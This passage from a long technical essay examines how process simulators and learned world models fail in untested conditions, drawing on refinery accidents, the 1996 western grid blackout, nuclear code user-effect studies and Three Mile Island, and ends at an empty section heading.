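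These systems often lack information about the plant. *FacProcessTwin* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to build twins of 16 production processes at an Australian food manufacturer. These twins are diagrams connected to live sensor data and are simpler than predictive simulations. The system took 5.2 minutes per twin, compared with 31.8 minutes for a person, and recovered 214 of the 225 process steps in the plant's documents. The right connection was ambiguous for 20 sensor signals, so the system referred them to an operator. A version without operator input got 15 of the 20 wrong, including a temperature critical for sterilization.

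The system also made 32 unnecessary connections to a second cooker because the documents did not specify which of the two cookers each process used. Pulse and colleagues conclude that richer plant data would help more here than a larger model. Changing the language model made almost no difference to how well the system recovered the process steps.

The Japanese survey gives a rough idea of how much AI could help by automating modelling. Building models and preparing data made up 21% of the complaints about soft sensors, and AI could plausibly take over most of that work. It could also ease the shortage of experienced engineers, rebuild a model after every change to the plant, and read maintenance logs so that the model accounts for events such as a reboiler being cleaned. Collecting data made up another 22% of complaints, and changes in the process 29%. Better software can reduce both problems,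 for instance by choosing the most informative measurements, but it still needs evidence from the plant.

The plant limits how quickly that evidence can be collected. An agent can write the reboiler equation in a second, but it needs 25 daily readings to reduce the noise in its estimate of U from 5% to 1%, and U itself falls by about 4% over those 25 days. More computing power does not shorten the wait, but an instrument with a 1% error would give the same precision in a single reading.

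## What happens in conditions the model was never tested in?

Most of the data that engineers use to keep a plant model accurate come from ordinary operation. Different physical effects dominate during start-up, shutdown and emergencies, and a plant may spend only a few days a year in these conditions. Those days are unusually dangerous. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *Tesoro Anacortes Refinery Investigation Report* (2014) cites an industry estimate that 60% to 75% of major incidents at continuous plants between 1970 and 1989 happened outside normal operation. If a plant spent 5% of its time outside normal operation, a 60% share would make major incidents almost 30 times as frequent per hour as in normal operation. A safety proof has to cover these conditions too, although engineers have the least evidence of the model's accuracy there.

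### Three kinds of gap

A model can fail in new conditions because a parameter is outside the range in which engineers fitted it, the model omits a physical effect, or something happens outside the model's boundary.

The relative volatility of benzene and toluene shows what happens when a parameter goes out of range. It is about 2.5 at atmospheric pressure and falls as the pressure rises. If a pressure upset brings it down to 2.0, a liquid that is half benzene gives off vapour that is 67% benzene instead of 71%. This small error recurs on every tray. Even if all the condensed liquid returns to the column, 99% purity at both ends takes about 10 ideal trays at 2.5 and more than 13 at 2.0. The equation is still right, so an engineer can fix the problem by measuring the volatility at the higher pressure.

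The model has no equation for foam. An engineer can lower the tray efficiency until the model matches a foaming column, but the match will fail when the amount of foam changes. To do better, somebody has to recognize that the column is foaming and add a description of foam to the model.

When an event lies outside the model's boundary, the model may still be correct for the column the engineers had in mind. Such events include the debris that blocked the tank's outlet in the earlier example and a tray that a maintenance crew installs incorrectly. Software can often detect an out-of-range parameter by comparing current conditions with the data used to fit the model. Missing physics and outside events are harder to detect because every measured input may look normal.

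### What goes wrong in distillation towers

Kister, in *What Caused Tower Malfunctions in the Last 50 Years?*, offers a rough guide to how often each kind of trouble occurs. Kister, an engineer at the contractor Fluor Daniel, collected 900 reported cases of malfunctioning towers from refineries, chemical plants and gas plants, and sorted them by cause. These are some of the categories:

| Cause | Cases | Up to 1991 | From 1992 |
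|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging and coking | 121 | 51 | 70 |
| Tower base and reboiler return | 103 | 52 | 51 |
| Abnormal operation (start-up, shutdown, commissioning) | 84 | 59 | 25 |
| Assembly mishaps | 75 | 39 | 36 |
| Misleading measurements | 64 | 33 | 31 |
| Foaming | 51 | 25 | 26 |
| Simulations | 47 | 12 | 35 |

Only about 5% of the cases are classed under simulations, but simulators were not necessarily right in the other 95%. An ordinary steady-state simulator models a clean, correctly assembled tower that is already running and has good instruments. Plugging, assembly mishaps and start-up accidents mostly fall outside what it models, so it made no predictions about them. For a safety proof, these categories probably matter more than the 47 cases blamed on the simulation.

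In 13 of the 47 cases, the simulator predicted poorly how components divide between liquid and vapour, usually because the components boil at nearly the same temperature. In another 13, all from 1992 or later, the simulation did not match the plant's data. Engineers had skipped graphical checks of the results in 10 cases, had the chemistry wrong in five, and had the tray efficiency wrong in five. Kister adds that simulations of chemical towers often leave out reactions such as decomposition, which is missing physics. A second liquid can also form in the tower when the model does not allow for one. Engineers can detect it by comparing the measured and simulated temperatures on each tray.

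Tray efficiency is easy to estimate for established processes, such as Kister's first example, the separation of benzene from toluene. It is harder to estimate for new processes and new types of equipment. The benzene column is therefore close to the best case for a process model, and we should not assume that evidence from it applies to an unfamiliar system.

These counts include only cases that somebody reported and Kister came across, and nobody counted the towers that ran without trouble, so the counts are not accident rates. Some of the growth since 1992 may reflect greater openness about failures, and the rise in simulation cases may mean that more engineers used simulators. The categories also overlap, so Kister's 31 causes add up to 1,259 cases in a survey of only 900. For example, 12 of the 15 start-up incidents that involved removing water also produced a pressure surge, which is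 a cause of damage in another category.

Encouragingly, reports of trouble during abnormal operation fell from 59 to 25 while the total for each period stayed about the same. Kister credits audits, better procedures, training, and systematic "what if" studies, in which engineers go through a plant and ask what could happen if each part failed. People can evidently find many outside events in advance if they look for them, though a falling count of reported cases is only weak evidence of how many they find.

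### Texas City: a reading that fell as the tower filled

In March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower while starting it up. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack, vaporized and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) explains how the 52 m tower could fill while its level reading fell.

After a misunderstanding about where the product should go, the control-room operator kept the outlet valve at the bottom closed. Feed ran into the tower for about three hours with little or no flow out:

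| Time | Level reading | Level according to the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The instrument covered only a 1.5 m span within the bottom 2.7 m of the tower. It calculated the level from the upward force of the liquid on a metal body hanging in it. That force depends on how much of the body is submerged and on the liquid's density, so technicians have to calibrate the instrument for the density at operating temperature. They had set this one for a specific gravity of 0.8 (water is 1). They should have been able to find the correct setting on a data sheet, but nobody had updated the sheet since 1975, when the tower handled a different feed. It was also in an engineer's office, and technicians did not usually receive it.

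When CSB tested the instrument after the accident, it found that a fully submerged body would give a reading of 100% at a specific gravity of 0.705. On the day, the liquid at the bottom had reached about 149 °C, where its specific gravity is only about 0.55. The force is proportional to density, so the reading should have been

0.55 / 0.705 = 78%

which is the figure on the operator's screen. As the liquid got hotter and lighter, the reading fell. The operator had seen the level drop during earlier start-ups and thought this was normal.

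The conversion from force to level is a very small model, and its density parameter was outside its valid range. The liquid had also risen above the metal body, so even a perfectly calibrated instrument would have shown only that the level was at or above the top of its range. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and dirt had made the sight glass unreadable for years.

A simple process simulator might have helped to prevent this accident, and no simulator caused it. Feed was entering the tower at about 20,000 barrels a day, and a faulty meter showed about 4,100 leaving through the bottom. Even with the faulty figure, a mass balance would have shown roughly 100 m³ an hour more entering the tower than leaving through the bottom, while the level was supposedly falling. The operator's screen showed the product leaving the unit but not the feed coming in. The CSB later used a mass balance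 to work out how far the night shift had filled the tower.

The instrument error was not new either. Kister lists 18 cases in which faulty level measurement or control let liquid rise too high in a tower. In one, reported in a 1991 book, a refinery insulated the chamber that held a level float. The liquid in the chamber stayed hot and light, so the instrument read low and the tower flooded. A condition can be new to a model, or to the people running a plant, even when other engineers have known about it for years.

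### Anacortes: steel on the safe side of a curve

A heat exchanger at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, burst in April 2010 while workers were starting up the exchangers beside it. Seven people died in the fire. Hydrogen had been damaging the exchanger's carbon steel for years. At high temperature and pressure, hydrogen can enter steel and react with the carbon in it, which opens tiny cracks that gradually join up.

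Refiners judge this risk with Nelson curves, which plot temperature against hydrogen pressure for each type of steel. Steel that operates below its curve is supposed to be safe. The designers chose carbon steel for this exchanger because its design conditions were below the carbon steel curve.

The curves were empirical and, according to a CSB safety alert, were based on process data that companies had reported voluntarily. CSB's *Preventive Maintenance* adds that the earlier version lacked several data points for failures below the curve. Voluntary reports are likely to make such a curve too optimistic, because early cracks are very hard to detect and companies cannot report damage they have not found.

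After the accident, CSB estimated that the steel had cracked in places that operated up to 67 °C (120 °F) below the curve. The plant had no thermometers between the exchangers, so the investigators calculated the temperatures with a process simulator and had to assume how dirt was distributed on the tubes. The hottest damaged area was just below the curve in the simulation, so a moderate error could mean it was actually above the curve, but only a very large error could mean the same for the coolest area. CSB concluded that refiners could not rely on the curve to predict or prevent such damage.

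The main gap here seems to be missing physics. The chart plots only temperature and hydrogen pressure, but the cracks followed the welds, where the manufacturer had not heat-treated the steel to relieve stress. An incident summary from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists that stress, 38 years of service and the inaccurate curve itself among the critical factors. The refinery had also used the curve with poor inputs, assessing the exchanger at a single design condition although dirty tubes changed the temperature considerably. CSB found only one surface temperature measurement, from 1998, and it may have been taken on a neighbouring exchanger of the same design.

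The start-up looked ordinary. One temperature rose by about 42 °C in three minutes, much as it had in the previous three start-ups. The exchanger stayed within its design temperature, and the pressure never got high enough to open the relief valve. The damaged steel had become too weak for conditions it had withstood before.

CSB's safety advice uses a much coarser rule, which treats carbon steel as vulnerable above 400 °F (204 °C) and 50 pounds per square inch of hydrogen. It recommends high-chromium steel in those conditions because that steel resists hydrogen attack. Like the wider models of the tank, this rule excludes some options that might have been safe, in this case uses of cheap steel, but it depends much less on the exact position of a curve. Tesoro's replacement exchangers use more resistant steel and have more instruments, though some of their carbon-steel parts still operate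 above 400 °F.

### The 1996 blackout: a stable grid in simulation

The Texas City and Anacortes accidents involved simple models, the first of an instrument and the second of a material. A blackout in August 1996 tested a detailed dynamic model of an entire power grid. Afterward, engineers could enter the sequence of events into the planners' model and check whether it reproduced what happened.

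On 10 August, a heavily loaded power line in the Pacific Northwest sagged too close to a tree and shut down. Other lines took up its load, and two of them failed about five minutes later. Thirteen generators at one hydroelectric plant then began to trip, and power swung back and forth across the grid. The swings grew until the lines between Oregon and California disconnected, 75 seconds after the first generator tripped. The western grid broke into four pieces, and 7.5 million customers lost power.

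In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) simulated these events with the standard model, which the western utilities had assembled from their own data. The simulated swings died away and the grid remained stable. The simulated drop in frequency after the generators tripped was only 60% of the real one. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) also notes that planners had expected the grid to recover from such conditions.

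The sagging line was an outside event in the sense that no equation predicts where a tree will grow. But the engineers did not ask the model to predict it. They started from accurate power flows about five minutes later, with that line already out of service, and entered the failures that followed. The result was still wrong. The model was missing a good deal of the grid's behaviour:

- It treated a long direct-current line to southern California as a simple link between two terminals. The real line had four, with controls that changed mode when the voltage fell and made the swings worse.
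- It left out the automatic system that raised output at other hydroelectric plants after the generators tripped. The extra power put more load on lines that were already under stress.
- It assumed that large steam power stations would quickly raise their output when the frequency fell, which many of them did not do.
- It left out slower voltage controls at plants on the lower Columbia River.
- It treated the demand for electricity too simply. Many customers were running motors for air conditioning and irrigation, which respond to voltage differently from heaters or lamps.

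After the first four corrections, the simulated swings still died away faster than the recorded ones. The engineers got a good match only when they also changed the model of demand. They compared the two using the damping ratio ζ, which is positive if swings shrink and negative if they grow. Each swing is exp(−2πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) times as large as the one before:

| Stage | Recorded damping | Growth per swing | Damping in the corrected model | Growth per swing |
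|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | About 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After other plants raised output | −2.66% | 18% | −2.62% | 18% |
| Just before the break-up | −7.62% | 62% | −6.35% | 49% |

The engineers had adjusted the model until it reproduced this event, so the match, though impressive, does not show how well the model would predict a different one. *Power System Model Validation* (2010), a white paper from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, warns against fitting a model to a single disturbance. It recommends looking for the best overall match across a range of conditions.

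Practice changed slowly. By the time Kosterev and colleagues published, western utilities had begun a large programme to verify their power plant data and, in the interim, were using the corrections to decide how much power the lines could carry. After another large blackout in 2003, in the north-eastern United States and Canada, investigators again recommended that the industry validate its models. Yet in 2010 NERC found that engineers still did not regularly compare models with measurements. It proposed adding periodic validation to its modelling standards, with checks after every significant change to the grid and comparisons with real disturbances whenever they occur. A 2014 study by WECC, the western grid's reliability organization, made such a comparison using a disturbance in May of that year.

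NERC's paper also proposed a stricter rule, that nobody should connect a device to the grid if it cannot be modelled. This resembles Omohundro's advice to build things that simple models describe well. The rule may prevent some cases of missing physics, but someone still has to check that the model supplied with a device is right. According to a workshop report from NASPI, a group that promotes precisely timed grid measurements, Bob Cummings of NERC said that many disturbances result from generator behaviour that nobody had modelled, and that bad models can lead operators to run an insecure grid without knowing it.

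### How much a clean record can show

A plant owner might answer that the plant has started up many times without an accident, so the model must be good enough. Simple statistics show how little such a record proves. If each start-up fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate for which that chance is still at least 5% satisfies

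(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This value of p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate because, at any higher rate, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5%.

| Start-ups without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 19 | 15% | 16% |
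| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

After 60 start-ups without an accident, the accident rate could still be nearly 5%. Dalrymple's example of a safety specification allowed a probability of harm of 10⁻⁴. An owner relying only on a clean record would need about 30,000 accident-free start-ups to support that figure for each start-up. The tower at Texas City had 19 start-ups in the five years before its accident, and at that rate 30,000 would take almost 8,000 years.

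The evidence is weaker for an unusual condition within a start-up. If a fault occurs in one start-up out of 20, a record of 60 start-ups includes about three examples of it. If all three succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate under that fault is 63%.

Exchangers in the same unit at Tesoro's Anacortes refinery had leaked during start-ups for more than a decade, so the company fitted a different type of gasket in August 2009. The next start-up had no leaks, and Tesoro's representatives later described that single start-up as evidence of success. After one leak-free start-up, the upper confidence bound on the probability of a leak is still 95%. Two operators reported leaks during the following start-up, on the night of the accident.

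The rule also assumes that every trial is alike, but the exchanger's steel weakened with each year of service, so the earlier start-ups had tested a stronger exchanger than the one that burst. Pooling records from many plants increases n, but it adds plants with different steel, feed and crews.

Near misses provide much more information than a count of accidents. None of the 19 start-ups at Texas City before 2005 had ended in an explosion, but that alone is consistent with a failure rate of up to 15%. In 15 of those start-ups, the liquid rose above the range of the level instrument, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. The CSB found that BP had not investigated these events. A model validator with that record would have known that the tower regularly operated with its liquid level outside the instrument's range.

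Running 30,000 simulated start-ups does not make up for the shortage of real ones. The simulations can show how a controller behaves according to the model, and they may reveal combinations of faults that nobody had considered. But the standard model of the western grid would have kept predicting stability no matter how many times engineers ran it with the same data. Engineers can do better by testing parts of a plant separately, because they get many more trials of a pump or valve than of a whole start-up. They then need evidence that the parts fail independently, and safeguards that depend on the same neglected maintenance may fail together.

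### Whether learned models can detect their own errors

Learned world models have the same difficulty with new conditions, and the limits of their valid range are harder to identify. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions under which it is valid, whereas the validity of a learned model depends on its training data and how well it generalizes from them. A common remedy is to train several versions of a model and treat disagreement between them as a warning, but this gives no warning when they all make the same mistake.

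In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The model's predictions there were wrong, but its versions still agreed with each other about as closely as they did elsewhere. A safety system that relied on disagreement between the versions let the car hit an obstacle.

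Cao and Bansal propose measuring the error directly while the system runs. Their world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, which describes the current state, and predicts the next list. At each step, their method works like this:

1. The software compares the state it predicted with the one it infers from the new images. The distance between them is the model's latest error.
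2. It uses recent errors to choose a radius around the next prediction. If an error exceeds the radius, the method becomes more cautious and tends to widen it. If errors stay inside, the radius can shrink.
3. It searches within that radius for the most dangerous state.
4. If that state is too dangerous, a backup controller takes over from the normal one.

In the experiments, the target was for errors to exceed the radius 20% of the time. Each such miss lowered the working target by 4 percentage points and each success raised it by 1, so the two balance at one miss for every four successes. The radius has a fixed maximum, set from errors on earlier runs. The system starts at this maximum, where it is most cautious, because it has no recent errors to use.

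The method stopped the simulated car from hitting the obstacle. Cao and Bansal also tried it on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With the world model's natural errors, the method had the fewest failures of those they compared, at a similar success rate. When they deliberately made the model's timing wrong or its images late, the method had the highest success rate. Another method, which treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, had fewer failures in those tests but often stopped the arm from finishing its task.

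Another 480 runs used a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. These runs replayed recorded movements, some of which had originally succeeded and some failed. In familiar conditions, all the methods rescued many of the failed movements. When the images arrived about two-thirds of a second late, the best rival method rescued only half as many as the new method.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It limits how often the model's error exceeds the radius, and says nothing directly about accidents. With the settings for the real arm, the guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 75%, the share of steps with such an error is at most

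0.2 + 0.25 + 17/T

where T is the number of steps. In a run of 20 seconds, or 300 steps, this allows the error to exceed the radius about half the time. The bound also assumes that the new run resembles the earlier ones used for calibration, which is doubtful in new conditions. Cao and Bansal themselves describe the method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees.

Even so, it can help before the first failure in a new condition. The car's prediction error rose as soon as the car reached the slippery area, which left time to steer away. The maximum radius offers some protection even earlier, as long as the error is no larger than those in the calibration runs. But these systems were trained on examples of failure, including 1,286 failed attempts by the simulated arm and 150 by the real one. A refinery has no comparable data on explosions, and if engineers simulate explosions instead,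 the training data will lack any physics the simulator lacks.

The three accidents suggest how such a monitor might perform in a plant. In the 1996 blackout, a good comparison of the model with live measurements could have revealed the error within about half a minute of the first generator trip. That might have been soon enough for an automatic response but would have left operators very little time.

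At Texas City, the result would probably have depended on the type of model. A learned model trained on earlier start-ups might have predicted, as the operator did, that the level reading would fall as the tower heated up. Its predictions would then have matched the readings while the tower filled, and the monitor would have become less cautious. A model with a mass balance would have predicted a rising level, and its predictions would have differed from the instrument's readings for hours.

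At Anacortes, no instrument measured the cracks in the steel, and the temperatures and pressures were close to those of earlier start-ups. A monitor that used only those measurements would probably have found nothing wrong until the exchanger burst.

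## Do engineers and operators trust their simulators too much?

A model with known weaknesses can still be useful if the people who rely on it doubt the right outputs. An engineer may believe an output that is wrong, or overlook how much a plausible output depends on choices made when setting up the model. An operator who trains on a simulator may learn to expect behaviour that the real plant does not show. There is evidence of all three errors, but also some evidence that engineers reject models they should believe.

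### One distillation problem, three answers

Sadeq, Duarte and Serth (1997), in *Anomalous Results from Process Simulators*, describe what happened when students ran a textbook problem on three commercial simulators. Two linked columns separate about 100 kmol an hour of ethylbenzene and styrene, with traces of other chemicals. All three simulators used the same equation for the properties of the mixture, yet they disagreed widely:

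| Source | Ethylbenzene left in the first column's bottom stream (kmol/h) | Styrene purity at the bottom of the second column |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 10.1 | 90% |
| Max | 10.1 | 90% |
| Hysim | 15.2 | 81% |
| Process | 19.3 | 71% |

Nothing in the inputs or outputs explained the difference. The researchers traced it to three constants for styrene in the simulators' databases: its critical temperature, its critical pressure, and a number that describes how its vapour pressure changes with temperature. Process's figure for ethylbenzene fell from 19.3 to 10.2 when they gave it the constants from Max, and Max's figure rose to 19.1 when they gave it the constants from Process.

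Styrene tends to polymerize when heated, so nobody had measured its critical temperature, and every database held an estimate. Max used 636 K and the other two used about 647 K. Standard estimation methods gave 635 to 639 K, which is one reason Sadeq and colleagues think Max was right. But the published tables agreed with 647 K, so an engineer who looked the value up would have found support for the figure that was probably wrong. Correcting that constant alone would have made the answer worse, raising the ethylbenzene figure from 19 to 30, because the errors in the constants partly cancelled.

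This problem was unusually sensitive because ethylbenzene and styrene boil only 9 °C apart. In a simpler column, the researchers varied one styrene constant over a wide range, which changed the styrene content of the bottom stream from 49% to 70%. With benzene and styrene, which boil 65 °C apart, the same variation changed the styrene content by less than half a percentage point. Such an error would probably matter little in the benzene and toluene column. The example therefore does not show that simulators are usually this unreliable, but an engineer with only one of the two bad simulators would have had no warning of the error.

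A final exam question that Silverstein set at the University of Kentucky came close to testing whether people would believe a simulator's bad answer (*Process Simulation Failure as a Learning Tool*, 2004). In it, a process simulator predicts that 72% of the feed to a reactor will react, a numerical solution in a mathematics package gives 85%, and an exact solution by hand gives 97%. All three use the same physical properties. Only one of the seven students chose the exact solution, and most chose the simulator.

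An exact solution has no numerical error, so Silverstein's marking is right if the algebra is right. But a student can reasonably distrust hand algebra, and seven students' responses to an invented example are weak evidence about working engineers.

A more telling exercise from the same course involved three linked columns whose material balances are so sensitive that changing one composition by 1% produces impossible flows. A simulator still returned a plausible answer. The students reported that answer instead of their own calculations because, they said, the simulator was "smarter" than they were.

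### Errors in practice

Experienced engineers make related mistakes, often by leaving something out. *Stifle Simulation Snafus* (Sloley, 2017) describes a heater that a plant added to the side of a distillation column. The model left out the weight of 21 m of liquid above the heater. That weight raised the pressure and therefore the boiling point, so the heating fluid wasn't hot enough to boil anything and the heater did not work.

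Sloley also gives examples of settings that users may not know they have accepted. One common heat exchanger program assumes that certain exchangers have no sealing strips, which stop fluid from bypassing the tubes. With that default, the program greatly underestimates the pressure drop. It works well once the user enters the right number of strips. At the Brazilian refinery, whether the optimizer classified the plant as steady depended largely on a tolerance that users had set themselves.

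Engineers may also turn to a simulator when they should be looking at the plant. In *Tower Doctor*, Kister recalls a refinery that asked for simulations to explain why one of its oils was so dark. Its engineers had already done an extensive simulation study and brought large volumes of output to the meeting. Kister still had a question about the tower, so a colleague went to the unit to look into a pressure reading.

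These cases don't show how common misplaced trust is, because people write about simulations that misled someone and seldom about those that were right.

### Seven analyses of one ammonia plant

A better way to measure the effect of users' choices is to have several teams analyze the same plant. The European ASSURANCE project did this between 1998 and 2001 with seven teams and an ammonia storage site that had one 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank and ten 100-tonne pressurized tanks. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. The teams produced risk analyses, not process simulations. They estimated how often equipment would fail and used models of leaks and gas clouds to calculate how far the harm would spread.

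Six of the teams gave numerical frequencies for a common list of accidents. The organizers then asked them to recalculate with the same pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries. These are five of the 11 accidents:

| Accident | Range with the teams' own assumptions (per year) | Highest ÷ lowest | Highest ÷ lowest with shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 20,000 | 6 |
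| 4-inch pipe from a pressurized tank breaks | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.8 × 10⁻³ | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 3,100 |

For the 10-inch pipe, for example, some teams counted 10 m and others 900 m, which changes the frequency by a factor of 90. One team assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed all year, a factor of 438. Together these choices can change the answer by a factor of almost 40,000, even if the teams agree on how strong the pipe is. Once the organizers settled these choices, the teams' estimates were within a factor of six.

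For the truck's unloading arm, settling the assumptions hardly reduced the disagreement between the teams' estimates. One team had split the accident into four possible causes, but found failure data for only one and had to guess the rest. Without that team, the remaining estimates differ by a factor of 40. For the truck's tank, the disagreement grew, mainly because one team's new estimate was more than 600 times its old one.

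The teams also disagreed about consequences. If a ship's tank burst and spilled refrigerated ammonia on the water, one team expected concentrations that could kill 1% of people to reach 65 m, while two others expected them to reach 10 km. Estimates of the share of ammonia that would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. Lauridsen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understood this kind of spill well.

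Other differences came from how teams interpreted the wording. For the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that the whole tank vanished at once. Others assumed that the inner tank failed and the concrete wall around it held the liquid, and one assumed that 40% of the roof broke. The project's final ranking of causes of uncertainty put the definition of the accident first, above every choice of model.

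This exercise probably overstates how much analysts disagree in ordinary practice. The teams visited the site only once, while analysts working for a plant's owner can ask its staff for details such as the length of a pipe. Even in this exercise, all the teams identified the most important accidents, and those that estimated frequencies largely agreed on which accidents were most and least likely.

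That is enough to decide what to fix first, but checking a safety specification with a numerical limit requires the numbers themselves. If the limit for an accident with the truck's unloading arm were 10⁻⁴ per year, five of the six original estimates would meet it and one would exceed it by a factor of 37.

The teams may not have known how uncertain they were. Lauridsen and colleagues describe an earlier European exercise on system reliability, in which each team's stated error range was much smaller than the differences between the teams' results.

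### User effects in nuclear safety codes

Nuclear engineers have studied this problem for longer. They use large programs, called system codes, to calculate what a reactor would do in an accident. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) defines a user effect as any difference between calculations that use the same code version and plant specifications.

The agency has long organized International Standard Problems (ISPs), exercises in which organizations calculate the same experiment and compare their results. Karwat (2000) summarized ISP-1 to ISP-43. In several of these exercises, users of the same code got widely varying results.

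A reactor vessel is three-dimensional, but a system code represents it mostly as a network of one-dimensional cells, and the user chooses how to divide it up. The user also sets uncertain quantities such as pressure losses, and may change the time step if the calculation has problems. Some users adjust these values until the result matches an experiment. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns that this can give the right answer for the wrong reasons, because the errors offset each other.

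Later exercises showed that newer codes had not reduced user effects as drastically as many people expected. Aksan (1993), in *User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations*, found that some differences attributed to users had other causes. The choice of computer and compiler can also change the results.

The BEMUSE programme (2004–2010) tested whether careful uncertainty analysis would help. *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011) reports 14 calculations of a large pipe break at the Zion nuclear plant in the United States. The most important quantity in such an accident is the highest temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel. The best estimates ranged from 1,185 K to 1,326 K, a difference of 141 K. The teams used several different codes, so this difference is not purely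 a user effect. Even the highest best estimate was 147 K below the regulatory limit of 1,473 K (1,200 °C).

Each team also calculated an uncertainty band, and most used a method based on a theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks. The user gives every uncertain input a range and a probability distribution, and the code runs 59 times with randomly drawn inputs. The chance that all 59 results fall below the 95th percentile is

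0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

so the user can be 95% confident that the highest result is at or above that percentile. The mathematics is sound, but it describes the results the code would produce with the chosen ranges, not what the reactor would do.

Those ranges depend on the user. The 14 bands overlapped only between 1,221 K and 1,238 K, so they could all contain the true temperature only if it lay in that 17 K interval. Three teams varied only conditions such as the initial power and pressure, and left out uncertainty about the code's equations. Some participants chose ranges that were too narrow, relying on judgement instead of enough comparisons with experiments. Glaeser and colleagues consider the most outstanding result to be that the uncertainty methods' results also depend on who uses them. They still regard the methods as mature enough for licensing and think it unreasonable to expect 14 identical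 answers.

### The training simulator and Three Mile Island

Operators can learn a false lesson from a training simulator even if it is accurate about everything it covers. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that controls the pressure of the cooling water. The operators used the level in this tank to judge how much water was in the whole system. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The level rose even though the reactor was losing water, so the operators thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling.

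The operators at Three Mile Island had trained on a simulator at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer. In its 1979 report, *The Need for Change*, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that this simulator could not show the pressurizer level rising while the pressure fell. If a simulator allows steam only in the pressurizer, any leak lowers the level and the pressure together. A trainee can practise on it for years and become more confident each time that a high level means plenty of water.

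The simulator was only one cause. The commission also criticized the operators' wider training, the written procedures and the design of the control room. The behaviour had also been seen before. In 1977 a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues about the danger, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

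An AI controller trained on such a simulator could learn the same false rule. Testing it on the simulator would not reveal the mistake, and neither would a proof based on the simulator's equations.

### Evidence that engineers are sceptical

Plant staff often distrust their models. The Japanese engineers usually blame the soft sensor when it disagrees with an analyser, and some operators switch off controllers. The nuclear exercises are also a sign of doubt, since organizations that fully trusted their codes would have little reason to spend years comparing them.

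Some models deserve more trust than they get. In an earlier stage of BEMUSE, ten teams simulated an experiment at LOFT, a test facility with a real nuclear core, and gave uncertainty bands for two peak temperatures and two times. Glaeser and colleagues report that nine of the ten bands contained the measured value for the first peak, nine for the second, six for the time when emergency water began to flow in, and all ten for the time when the core had cooled. In total, 34 of the 40 bands (85%) contained the measured value.

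The bands were supposed to contain the true value at least 90% of the time, or in at least 36 of the 40 cases. The shortfall is small, and the 40 results are not independent, because they all concern one experiment. But the measurements had been available for years, so the test was not blind, and good results should have been easier to get. It was also hard to tell the most useful bands from the least useful, because a very wide band can contain the true value without narrowing it down much. For the first peak, the widths ran from 138 K to 471 K.

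The ammonia teams did well where they understood the physics. For pipes connected to the refrigerated tank, most of them used a standard equation for liquid flow, and their release rates agreed to within a factor of about two. Sloley similarly notes that, within the same simulator, the equation for the pressure drop of water in a steel pipe is usually very good, while those for tray efficiency or for gas and liquid flowing together can be badly wrong. An engineer who trusts or doubts all of a simulator's equations equally will be wrong about some of them.

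### Which remedies work

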